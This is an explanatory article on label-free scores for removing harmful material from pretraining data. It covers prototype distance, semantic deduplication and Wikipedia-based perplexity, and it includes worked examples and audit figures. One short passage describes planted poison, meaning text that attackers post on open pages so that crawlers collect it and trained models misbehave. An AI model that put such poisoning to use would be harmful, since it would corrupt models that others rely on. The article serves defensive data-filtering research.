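# Label-free scoring for removing harmful examples from pretraining data

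## What label-free scores are and what it would mean for them to find harm

Developers of large AI models first train them on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text or images taken mostly from the web. Before training, they discard much of the raw material. One way to do this, called pruning, is to compute a number for every document or image, rank the collection by that number and remove one end of the ranking. The number is a label-free score if it comes from computation alone, without anyone judging the example being scored. Researchers designed such scores to find redundant, useless or low-quality data. Harmful material may collect at the same end of the ranking, but whether it does can depend on the score and the kind of harm.

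### From web crawl to training corpus

Text corpora usually begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation gathers in repeated snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in detail how its developers processed this data. They took 104 snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the plain text. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Simple rules removed documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, and a small classifier kept only English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact duplicates. Removing these, along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents. The team sorted them by topic and automatic quality score into 480 bins, to be used for drawing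 the training mix.

The output is too large for people to read. At a minute per document, reading the 9.7 billion documents would take about 81,000 people a working year of 2,000 hours each. Other corpora are similarly large. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) filtered from 96 snapshots.

Instead of reading everything, people can label a sample and train a classifier on it, but someone must first define what counts as harmful, collect examples and judge them, then repeat the work for other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) extended an English pipeline to other languages, starting from the roughly 60% of extracted documents that had failed an English-language filter. A label-free score avoids most of this work. It requires running a model over the data, but nobody has to anticipate the harm.

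Developers still mostly use dedicated filters for harmful content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a 20.7-trillion-token corpus whose web pipeline includes a blocklist of malicious domains and a classifier for sensitive content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists automated filters for pornographic material and personal data, and defers tailored detection of individual harms to later training runs.

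### Kinds of harm

Web filters commonly target sexual material and hate speech. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common they are by running a GPT-4 prompt over three million pages, one million each from raw Common Crawl and its cleaned derivatives, C4 and FineWeb. It separated toxic pages, which promote a harm or carry it out, from topical pages, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web counts as toxic, while a debate about drug policy counts as topical. In raw Common Crawl, 4.1% of pages were toxic. Sexual content made up 2.2% of all pages, and hate and violence made up 0.2%. These figures have a sizeable error. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the prompt found 79% of the toxic pages, and only 61% of those in the hate and violence category. Separating toxic from topical pages is difficult for any automatic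 score, because a page that helps people through suicidal thoughts shares much of its vocabulary with one that romanticises suicide.

Dangerous technical knowledge, by contrast, can come from documents that have nothing wrong with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model trained on them better able to assist with harmful tasks in biology. Filtering out such text can work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, and the targeted capability stayed suppressed in tests with up to 10,000 steps of adversarial further training.

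A dataset should contain no illegal images, above all none that depict child sexual abuse. Even deleting them requires care. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) pointed out that because the image dataset LAION-5B consists of links, anyone who compared the versions before and after a clean-up could find where the removed images were.

Planted poison is material that an attacker puts where a crawler will collect it, to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines one way to do this, posting on public discussion pages that are open to any visitor, and measures whether the injected text survives crawling, extraction and filtering.

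Reuel and colleagues grouped these kinds of data by how they cause harm. Some data, such as illegal images, breach a legal or ethical principle simply by being in the dataset, while other data, such as virology papers, are a problem only because of their effect on the model. Reuel and colleagues put poison in the first group, but for detection it belongs in the second, because a poisoned page can read like any other page and the damage appears only in the trained model.

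Sexual and hateful text is objectionable as content, but training on it has mixed effects on a model. In the experiments of *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), more toxic pretraining data led to more toxic output without intervention. Yet a model pretrained on 10% toxic data responded better to later detoxification, by prompting or by steering its internal activations, than a model trained on clean data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the evidence so far as suggesting that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity does not. For image generators, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering the training data lowered the rate of unsafe outputs under adversarial prompts by about a third, from 28.2% to 18.3%.

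Comparing a score with hand labels can show whether it finds harmful content. Testing whether it finds data with harmful effects is far more expensive, because it requires training models with and without the data the score would remove, then comparing the models.

### How much human judgement a score uses

Label-free scores vary in how fully they avoid labels. At one extreme, they use no labels at any stage. For example, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) ranks images by their distance to the nearest cluster centre in the embedding space of a model that was itself trained without labels.

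A developer who trains a small language model on Wikipedia and ranks web pages by how well the model predicts them makes one judgement, that Wikipedia is clean. The quality score in *Olmo 3* depends on a similar choice. Its developers used four collections of explanations, instructions and chat conversations as examples of good text and a sample of the filtered web as examples of bad text, without labelling individual pages. The choice of a clean reference corpus determines which text looks abnormal. If the reference is written in formal English, the score may rank dialect low along with abuse.

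A seed-set score measures how closely each document in the corpus resembles a small collection of known harmful examples. It is only partly label-free, because someone has to gather those examples, and it is not guaranteed to detect kinds of harm that the collection lacks.

With full labels, a classifier learns from many examples judged harmful or harmless. A model can do the judging. Mendu and colleagues trained their classifier on 253,000 pages that GPT-4 had labelled using a prompt. People wrote the taxonomy and the prompt, and experts checked 491 pages.

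### Perplexity and embeddings

Many text scores start from perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, the product is 1/256 and perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Replacing the last token with one of probability 1/4,096 raises perplexity to 16. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same replacement raises perplexity by little more than half a percent, so a short strange passage barely changes the perplexity of a long ordinary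 document.

Nothing in the formula refers to harm. A fluent racist essay can have low perplexity, while a harmless list of machine parts can have high perplexity. The value also depends on the model's training data, so the same formula can stand at two places in the order above. Using a model trained on the general web involves no judgement of what is clean, but using one trained on Wikipedia does. *When Less is More* (2023) compared perplexity with two other scores for pruning the pretraining data of language models. The aim was to preserve or improve the trained model's performance, and the paper did not consider harm.

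Other scores work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, by which a model represents an example, and similar examples receive similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the product of two lists a and b taken entry by entry and summed, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. With only two numbers per example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a summed product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 and their distance is 0.04. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) has a summed product of zero and a distance of 1. Which texts count as similar depends on the model. If its embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, a news report of a massacre and a text that celebrates the massacre may have a small cosine distance.

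### Counting what a score removes

Recall is the share of all harmful examples that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed examples that are harmful. Lift is recall divided by the share of the corpus that the filter removes, so a lift of 1 is no better than removing examples at random.

A developer might have a corpus of a billion documents, of which a million (0.1%) are harmful, and discard the 200 million with the worst scores.

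| | Lift 1 | Lift 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| Harmful documents removed | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Harmful documents remaining | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 199.8 million | 199.2 million |
| Precision | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Harmful share of what remains | 0.1% | 0.025% |

A filter that discards a fifth of the corpus can have a lift of at most 5, so a lift of 4 is close to the maximum. It removes most of the harmful documents, but 200,000 still go into training, and 249 of every 250 discarded documents are harmless. Precision equals lift times the base rate, so the score would need a lift of 500 for half of the discarded documents to be harmful. That is possible only if the developer discards no more than 0.2% of the corpus. Lift can also fall below 1. At a lift of 0.5, the filter removes 100,000 harmful documents, and the remaining 900,000 make up 0.11% of the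 smaller corpus, a higher concentration than before filtering.

When a pipeline discards nearly everything, lift stays close to 1 even for a good filter, so the harmful share of what remains is a better measure. The survey by Mendu and colleagues allows a rough comparison, in which toxic pages made up 4.1% of the raw Common Crawl sample and 3.9% of the FineWeb sample. The share of toxic sexual pages was lower in FineWeb (0.9%, against 2.2% in Common Crawl), but the share of pages promoting self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting, was higher (1.6%, against 0.9%). The samples are separate and the labels imperfect, but the results give little reason to expect quality filtering to remove harm in general.

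Low precision matters less if the developer was going to discard the worst fifth of the data for quality anyway, since any harmful pages in it are removed without losing additional data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. The unfiltered sample gave the lowest prediction loss for models of 330 million parameters or more that were trained long enough. The experiments were small compared with commercial training runs, and loss doesn't measure harm. But if the trend holds, developers with enough computing power will have less reason to prune for quality, and the safety benefit alone will have to justify removing 249 harmless pages for each harmful one.

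### The question in 2024 and since

This line of work starts from the problem as two 2024 research agendas stated it, though both are now partly out of date. Reuel and colleagues asked how methods for identifying problematic data could scale to datasets of trillions of tokens. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, judged existing filters insufficient. Those filters used hand-written rules or narrowly trained classifiers, although harm often depends on context, and they removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. Anwar and colleagues also asked whether auditing tools could find harmful data from the text itself, or from how a model's handling of each example changes during training. The method they cited for the second approach needed a few examples of each type of data,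 and its developers had applied it only to images.

The case for filtering has grown stronger since. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many benign documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available for models whose weights anyone can download. There has been much less progress in identifying the data to remove. The same framework lists reliable identification at scale as an unsolved problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still cites problems with cost, filtering errors, the many languages of the web and the dependence of harm on context. A label-free score would reduce the cost and perhaps the difficulty of covering many languages. Whether it can limit errors and account for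 context still has to be shown, because it is built without labels marking what is harmful.

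## Distance to the nearest cluster centre

*Beyond neural scaling laws* ranks images from typical to unusual, using a score that needs no labels at any stage. If harmful content always fell in the same part of that ranking, developers could remove it without defining what counts as harmful.

### How the score works

The team first ran every image through SwAV, an image model that learns without labels, and took the numbers from one of its last layers as the embedding. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that starts from k provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats until the groups settle. The score of an image x is its cosine distance to the nearest of the centres c₁ … c_k:

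score(x) = min over j of [ 1 − cos(x, cⱼ) ]

In the paper's terms, images near a centre are easy and images far from every centre are hard. The easy images in a class look much alike, while the hard ones are unusual. The team discarded the easy images and trained a new model on the rest.

They compared ten scores on ImageNet, more than a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. Eight of the scores came from earlier work and needed the class labels. One of the strongest of these, memorization, measures how much more often a model classifies an image correctly when that image was in its training data, and it takes a great deal of computation. The other two were prototype distance and a variant that used the class labels to place the centres. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. Training on all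 of ImageNet gave 90.85%.

| Share of images kept | Random pruning | Prototype distance | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.82 | 90.25 | 90.21 |
| 80% | 89.88 | 90.47 | 90.66 |
| 70% | 89.11 | 89.46 | 89.84 |
| 60% | 88.21 | 88.55 | 89.03 |

Discarding a fifth of the images by prototype distance lowered the score by 0.38 points. Scores for the same model varied by about half a point either way when it was trained from different random starts, so the drop is too small to distinguish from chance. With 60% of the images kept, the score was only slightly better than with random pruning.

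Accuracy varied little between 200 and 10,000 clusters. With a fifth of the images discarded, it stayed between 89.85% and 90.57% for every setting the team tried in that range. It fell to 88.67% with 50,000 clusters and 88.35% with a single cluster, both worse than random pruning.

Pruning also changed the mix of classes. Most photographs scored low in some classes and high in others, so a single cut-off removed much of some classes and little of others. Every pruning method except random pruning had this effect. The team corrected it by keeping at least half as many images in each class as equal pruning across classes would have kept. That correction needs class labels, which a web corpus doesn't have.

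If a kind of harmful content behaves like one of these ImageNet classes, almost all of it could fall at one end of the ranking. Pruning would then remove nearly all of it or nearly none, and a developer couldn't tell which from the score alone.

### Why keep the hard examples

The reason for keeping the hard end comes from a mathematical model of learning. Each example x is a list of N random numbers. A fixed rule, the teacher, labels it +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum, T · x. A student must recover the teacher's weights T from P labelled examples. Before pruning, a rough preliminary student with weights J, called the probe, scores each example by its margin, where y is the label:

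margin = y × (J · x)

Examples with a larger margin lie further inside their class, away from the boundary between the classes, and are easier.

Which examples are worth keeping depends on P/N, the number of examples per weight. When data are scarce, easy examples help the student find roughly where the boundary runs. When data are abundant, easy examples are redundant, and only examples near the boundary can fix its position more exactly. Keeping the hard examples therefore works better than random pruning when data are abundant, but worse when they are scarce. The team found the same reversal when they trained an image classifier on parts of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs.

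With random selection, error in this model falls in proportion to 1/P, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. If a developer had a perfect score and pruned a larger fraction of the collection as it grew, error could fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

Real scores are imperfect, and the theory measures their error as the angle between the probe's weights and the teacher's. Suppose each example consists of two numbers and the teacher uses only the first, so T = (1, 0). A probe that is off by 20 degrees has J = (0.94, 0.34). The example (0.2, 2) is close to the true boundary, with a margin of 0.2, but the probe gives it a margin of 0.87. The example (1, −2.7) has a true margin of 1, but the probe gives it 0.02. A developer relying on this probe would keep the second example and discard the first, even though the first is more informative.

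Such errors limit how much pruning can achieve. For a very large collection and an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the data does not reduce error further. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

The theory covers margins, which require labels. Prototype distance is a substitute supported by the ImageNet results rather than by a derivation. A good score of either kind identifies examples that help a model learn its task, and a harmful example may help as much as any other. Whether to discard the examples nearest to their cluster centres or those farthest away also depends on the amount of data, so a large project may keep examples that a small project should discard.

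### Where harmful documents would fall

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and each embedding has two numbers. Each embedding then points in some direction in a plane, and the cosine distance between two documents depends only on the angle between them. K-means with two clusters has placed one centre near (1, 0), in the middle of the ordinary pages, and the other near (0, 1), among 200 almost identical pages of pornographic spam. Five extremist essays lie apart from everything else, 40 degrees from the first centre.

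| | Documents | Angle to nearest centre | Prototype distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic spam | 200 | up to 2° | up to 0.0006 |
| Ordinary pages | 795 | 10° to 30° | 0.015 to 0.134 |
| Extremist essays | 5 | 40° | 0.234 |

A developer who discards the easiest 20% removes all the spam and keeps all five essays. The lift is 5 for the spam, the maximum when 20% is discarded, and 0 for the essays. Discarding the hardest 20% removes the five essays and 195 ordinary pages but keeps all the spam.

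The score separates the spam from the essays only because the spam is repetitive. If supporters had reposted one extremist manifesto on hundreds of sites, the copies would score as easy, like the spam. A varied collection of pornography could score towards the hard end.

The number of clusters can also move a document from one end of the ranking to the other. With many more clusters, one centre might fall very close to the essays. Their distance would drop to nearly zero and they would become easy examples, although the corpus had not changed. The ImageNet results don't rule this out, because they show that average accuracy is stable across a wide range of cluster numbers, and five documents in a thousand can change places without much effect on an average.

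### The same ranking for every definition of harm

Prototype distance depends only on the embeddings, so if a developer adopted a new definition of harm, every distance would stay the same and pruning would discard the same documents. A virology paper gets the same score whether the developer fears biological weapons or wants a model that is good at biology.

Suppose a filter removes r of the n documents in a corpus, and a definition of harm labels m of the n as harmful. If every set of m documents were equally likely to be the harmful set, each removed document would be harmful with probability m/n. The filter would remove r × m/n harmful documents on average, so expected recall would be r/n and expected lift would be 1. A score that beats random pruning under some definitions of harm must therefore do worse than random under others.

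The best reply to this argument is that harmful documents are not a random set. Spammers produce pages in bulk from templates, so a score that detects repetition may well detect spam. Regularities like this could give prototype distance a high lift for one kind of harm in one corpus. But confirming this requires labelling a sample and checking where the harmful documents fall in the ranking, and the result may differ for another kind of harm or a later crawl.

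A better embedding model would not solve this problem. Even if the model placed pornography in a region of its own, far from all other images, the score would still measure only an image's distance to its nearest centre, not which centre that is. A typical pornographic image and a typical picture of a beach would both be close to their centres, so both would count as easy.

### Deduplication and pruning at web scale

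Web data contain far more repetition than ImageNet, and the clustering was first applied on a large scale to remove it. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) looked for near-copies that exact matching misses, such as the same photograph with a different crop or colour filter. They embedded 440 million captioned images from LAION with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They then divided the images into 50,000 clusters and compared every pair within each cluster. Pairs above a chosen cosine similarity counted as duplicates, and from each group of duplicates they kept only the image farthest from the cluster centre.

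Half of the images had a duplicate at a similarity of 0.97 or more. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found". Removing 37% of the data did not lower the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on the remainder, and removing 50% lowered it by less than half a point. The procedure took about 1% of the computation needed for training.

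Deduplication keeps one copy from each group, so its recall depends on whether we count files or distinct images. If a crawl contains 1,000 copies of an abusive image, deduplication removes 999, which is a recall of 99.9% for files and zero for distinct images. The remaining copy of an illegal image is still illegal, but having fewer copies helps when repetition causes the harm. For example, Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which deduplication reduced memorization by language models and therefore the risk to privacy.

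The paper also distinguishes redundant data from misleading data, which make a trained model worse. Mislabelled examples are clearly misleading when a model learns from labels. The paper notes that it is much less clear what would count as misleading when a model learns without labels, and the method does not try to remove misleading data.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) combined deduplication with prototype distance and applied both to text. They removed a quarter of their Common Crawl documents as semantic duplicates, clustered the rest again and discarded those nearest the new centres. A 6.7-billion-parameter language model trained on the selected text matched one trained on randomly chosen text in about 20% fewer steps.

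This order of steps changes the outcome of the two-dimensional example. Deduplication reduces the 200 spam pages to one. That page no longer has the neighbours that kept a centre nearby, so after the second clustering it probably lies far from every centre. Discarding the easy documents then leaves it in the corpus with the five essays.

The same problem with duplicates appeared in images. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, found that duplicates dominated the clusters in web data, so distance to a centre was not a meaningful measure of difficulty until they had deduplicated the collection. They also varied the amount of pruning between clusters, using a measure of each cluster's complexity:

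C = d_inter × d_intra

Here d_intra is the average distance of a cluster's members from their centre, and d_inter is the average distance from that centre to the 20 nearest other centres. Each cluster's target share of the final dataset is proportional to exp(C/0.1), where C is the cluster's complexity. A tight cluster with d_intra = 0.01 and d_inter = 0.2 has a complexity of 0.002, while a loose and remote one with d_intra = 0.3 and d_inter = 0.4 has a complexity of 0.12. If these were the only two clusters, their target shares would be about 24% and 76%, whatever their original sizes. A cluster with too few images to fill its share can keep all of them. In the other clusters, the method discards the images nearest the centre.

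On LAION, this approach produced a model 1.1 points more accurate on ImageNet than one trained on the full dataset, using 27.7% of the training computation. But the rule could increase the proportion of rare harmful images. Suppose a developer prunes a million images in 500 clusters to 280,000, an average of 560 per cluster. If 400 harmful images form a varied cluster far from the others, and the rule allots that cluster more than the average, all 400 can stay. Their share of the dataset then rises from 0.04% to 0.14%.

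Semantic deduplication has since become a common part of data preparation. NVIDIA documents it as a feature of its data-curation software. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes the company's video models, reports that clustering the training videos into 10,000 groups and removing duplicates eliminated about 30% of the data. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for web text, reports clusters in which up to 99.96% of documents were duplicates. The pipeline replaces the usual fixed similarity threshold with a weighted vote, because a fixed threshold removed too many documents in borderline cases, including valuable technical ones. These changes improve the detection of redundant data but do not help identify harmful examples.

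### Evidence on harmful content

None of these papers reports a direct test of whether prototype distance or cluster pruning removes harmful content. Researchers who took safety precautions did so separately from these methods. Abbas and colleagues, for example, blurred every human face in the LAION images they used in their experiments on cluster complexity.

The closest evidence concerns social bias. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on deduplicated versions of LAION-400M and observed that semantic deduplication could worsen bias. They modified the method to favour under-represented concepts when choosing which images to keep. Models trained on the resulting data did better on fairness measures for two datasets of images of people and performed as well as before on standard benchmarks. In the original SemDeDup experiments, the choice of which duplicate to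 keep had made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy. A pruning decision can therefore affect fairness even if it barely changes accuracy. *FairDeDup* measured the behaviour of trained models, so its results can't show how much harmful material a filter removes.

A direct test would take fairly little compute, because no model would have to be trained on the pruned data. A researcher could take web pages with toxicity labels, like those that Mendu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, embed and cluster them, and calculate the lift at both ends of the ranking for each category of harm. Repeating the calculation with different embedding models and numbers of clusters would show whether the result was stable.

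### Inspecting clusters instead of documents

Prototype distance ignores which cluster a document belongs to, but a human reviewer could use that information. If harmful documents form their own clusters, the reviewer can look at a few examples from each cluster and delete the harmful clusters entirely. This requires human judgement, but each judgement covers many documents. In the SemDeDup experiments, each of the 50,000 clusters held 8,800 images on average. Viewing 20 images from each cluster, at five seconds per image, would take about 1,400 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

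Developers already inspect clusters for other purposes. Tirumala and colleagues manually inspected clusters of web documents and quickly found dense groups of Nike shoe advertisements generated from one template with small changes. The *CuraWeb* team used manual spot checks to identify the main types of redundancy in its corpus. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes a search engine, built from the developers' embeddings and clusters, that accepts text or video queries over the whole training set. A reviewer could use such a tool to look for harmful material, but only the kinds they thought to search for.

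Templated advertisements are easy to find because they fill entire clusters. If only 1% of the images in a cluster are harmful, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer must view about 300 images per cluster, or 15 million in total, which would take one person more than ten working years. A large developer could pay for that review. But in an average cluster of 8,800 images, the reviewer would have to choose between deleting 8,712 harmless images and keeping 88 harmful ones, unless someone sorted the cluster image by image.

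How often a reviewer misses harmful examples depends on whether the clusters match the categories the reviewer cares about. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, some ImageNet classes, such as snakes, fell mainly into a few clusters, while others were scattered across many. The supplement to *FairDeDup* shows stock close-ups of people split into separate clusters by gender presentation and age. One kind of abusive image could likewise be split by the people or setting it shows, and make up a small part of many clusters. With text, some clusters are also likely to mix harmful and harmless examples. A cluster about massacres might contain both news reports and celebrations, and a reviewer who saw only the reports would approve it.

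Isolated documents are especially hard to find this way, because k-means assigns every document to a cluster, however poorly it fits. In the two-dimensional example, the five essays are in the same cluster as the 795 ordinary pages, and a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including any of them. The reviewer could instead look at the documents farthest from the centre, which would find the essays immediately in this example. In web data, many harmless but unusual documents would also be far from the centre, and the reviewer would have to judge them one at a time because they have little in common.

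## Perplexity under a model of clean text

Prototype distance compares the documents in a corpus with one another, whereas a perplexity score can compare them with outside text that the developer considers clean. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) included such a score in a pipeline for processing Common Crawl, with Wikipedia as the clean text.

### The CCNet procedure

The pipeline first removes duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, and sorts the remaining pages by language. For each of 48 languages, the team trained a small 5-gram model on that language's Wikipedia. The model estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs in the training text.

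Many sequences on the web never occur in Wikipedia, so raw counts would give them a probability of zero. The team therefore used Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a little from every observed count and redistributes it using shorter sequences. Suppose a four-token sequence occurs ten times in Wikipedia and four different tokens follow it, one of them five times. With a discount of 0.75 per distinct following token, smoothing frees 4 × 0.75/10 = 0.3 of the probability. The most common following token has a probability of (5 − 0.75)/10 = 0.425 plus part of the 0.3. A token that never follows this sequence in Wikipedia has a probability of 0.3 times its probability given only the last three tokens. If that probability is 0.001, the result is 0.0003.

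The pipeline then ranks the pages in each language by perplexity and splits them into three equal bands, from the head (lowest perplexity) to the tail (highest). Each language needs its own cut-offs because the models learned from very different amounts of text, about 45 times as much for English as for Gujarati. Scoring takes little compute. A snapshot of roughly three billion pages took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores, and the language models accounted for only 13% of the computing time in the main stage.

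The bands track at least one kind of quality. When Wenzek and colleagues trained English word embeddings on each band and tested them on analogies, the scores were 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. They removed nothing, because they thought some of the tail could be useful for particular applications. Other developers have used the score to discard data. For *CCMatrix* (2019), a collection of translated sentence pairs from the web, the team kept only documents with low perplexity. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using the CCNet models more narrowly, to discard badly scanned documents, with a cut-off chosen by hand for each collection.

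### What high perplexity reflects

Wenzek and colleagues found journalism and other well-written text in the head. The tail contained pages of keywords, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The score can catch incoherent text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a perplexity filter passed only about 1% of one kind of machine-generated nonsense page after the HTML tags were removed.

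Hateful prose can have a low perplexity because the model uses only a few tokens at a time. A racist essay can consist almost entirely of short word sequences that also occur in Wikipedia articles on history, migration and crime. Suppose ordinary prose on these subjects has a perplexity of 200, and a 500-token essay contains five slurs, each 5,000 times less probable than a typical token. The slurs multiply the essay's perplexity by 5,000^(5/500), or about 1.09, raising it to 218. A list of unconnected keywords, with an average probability of 1/5,000 per token, has a perplexity of 5,000, so it falls in the high-perplexity tail while the essay stays among ordinary prose.

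Abuse is easier to catch in short texts. Two such slurs in a 20-token comment would raise its perplexity from 200 to about 470. That could put the comment in the high-perplexity tail, alongside harmless comments written in the same informal style.

### An audit of Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested whether perplexity separates harmful pages from the rest. They randomly sampled 1% of the files in the November/December 2020 crawl and kept the English text, which gave them 5,835,339 pages. They computed each page's perplexity under a model of high-quality text, following the CCNet method, and split the pages into three equal bands.

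Luccioni and Viviano used three detectors for hate speech. Delimit is a neural classifier trained on social media posts. HateSonar is a simpler statistical classifier trained on posts from web forums and Twitter. The third detector counted terms from a list based on Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary. Because single terms produce many false alarms, it flagged a page as hateful only if the page contained at least three. For sexual content, they had only a list of terms taken from adult websites.

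The table shows the percentage of pages that each method flagged. Luccioni and Viviano reported percentages for the whole sample and the two outer bands. The middle band's percentage follows from these, because the whole-sample percentage is the average of the three bands. The last two columns give the recall and lift of a filter that discards the tail.

| Pages flagged by | Whole sample | Head | Middle | Tail | Recall | Lift |
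|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more sexual terms | 2.36 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 3.97 | 56% | 1.68 |
| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.11 | 76% | 2.29 |
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 90% | 2.71 |
| 1 or more hateful terms | 17.78 | 18.95 | 17.20 | 17.19 | 32% | 0.97 |
| 3 or more hateful terms | 6.38 | 6.19 | 4.69 | 8.26 | 43% | 1.29 |
| 10 or more hateful terms | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 1.70 | 49% | 1.47 |
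| HateSonar | 4.02 | 3.47 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 42% | 1.27 |
| Delimit | 5.24 | 5.77 | 4.29 | 5.66 | 36% | 1.08 |

The tail holds a third of all pages, so recall is the flagged share of the tail divided by three times the flagged share of the whole sample. This gives 1.98/(3 × 0.73) = 0.90 for pages with ten or more sexual terms and 5.66/(3 × 5.24) = 0.36 for pages flagged by Delimit. Discarding a third of the pages at random would give a recall of 0.33 in both cases. The highest possible lift is 3.

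Discarding the tail removes about 1.9 million pages from this sample. These include roughly 38,500 of the 42,600 pages with ten or more sexual terms and about 110,000 of the 306,000 pages that Delimit flagged.

A stricter filter that kept only the head would remove 96% of the pages with ten or more sexual terms, but it would raise the share of pages that Delimit flags from 5.24% to 5.77%. Its lift for Delimit's flags is 0.95, slightly worse than discarding two thirds of the pages at random.

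Recall for sexual content rises with the number of sexual terms on a page. A page with one term may be a health article or a film review, while a page with ten or more is probably often a list of video titles and search keywords, which a model trained on Wikipedia predicts badly. If so, the high recall depends on how pornographic websites are written, and an explicit story in conventional prose could still have low perplexity.

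Luccioni and Viviano also found a low correlation between perplexity and each detection method across all pages. They concluded that perplexity filtering removes many sexual websites but misses much of the hate speech.

### Errors in the detectors

These figures measure recall of the pages that the detectors flagged, which may differ from the pages that are actually harmful. The three hate detectors flagged similar proportions of the sample, but each found clear cases of hate speech that the others missed. Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages and found that the word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories. Many of the pages flagged by Delimit were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

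Many of the flags are probably false alarms, at least under a strict definition of hate. The 2021 audit flagged 4% to 6%, far above the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues found for hate and violence, or about 0.3% after allowing for the pages their prompt missed.

That many false alarms could hide almost any result. Suppose only one in ten of Delimit's flags marks a page that promotes hate. If the false alarms are spread evenly across the three bands, those in the tail make up 30% of all flags. The tail holds 36% of all flags, so the other 6% are genuine, which gives a recall of 60% for genuine hate. But if 40% of the false alarms fall in the tail, as could happen if many are pornography, they make up the entire 36%, and recall is zero. The audit shows that perplexity hardly separates the pages Delimit flags from other pages, but not how well it would find hate speech under a narrower definition.

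Newer detectors haven't removed this uncertainty. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters, including a word list related to the one used in 2021, on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators judged 500 sampled sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the proportion may be lower for typical flags. The filters also missed harmful content. A separate moderation model classed 2,948 of the sentences that passed all four filters as toxic or unfair to a group.

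The result for sexual content is more reliable. Recall increases steadily as the threshold becomes stricter, and a page with ten or more terms taken from adult websites is unlikely to be a false alarm.

### Dialects and smaller languages

The blog comments that Wenzek and colleagues found in the tail suggest that discarding high-perplexity pages also removes harmless informal writing. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for a related bias in 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, including an n-gram perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia. They compared the filters' scores for web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and pages in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

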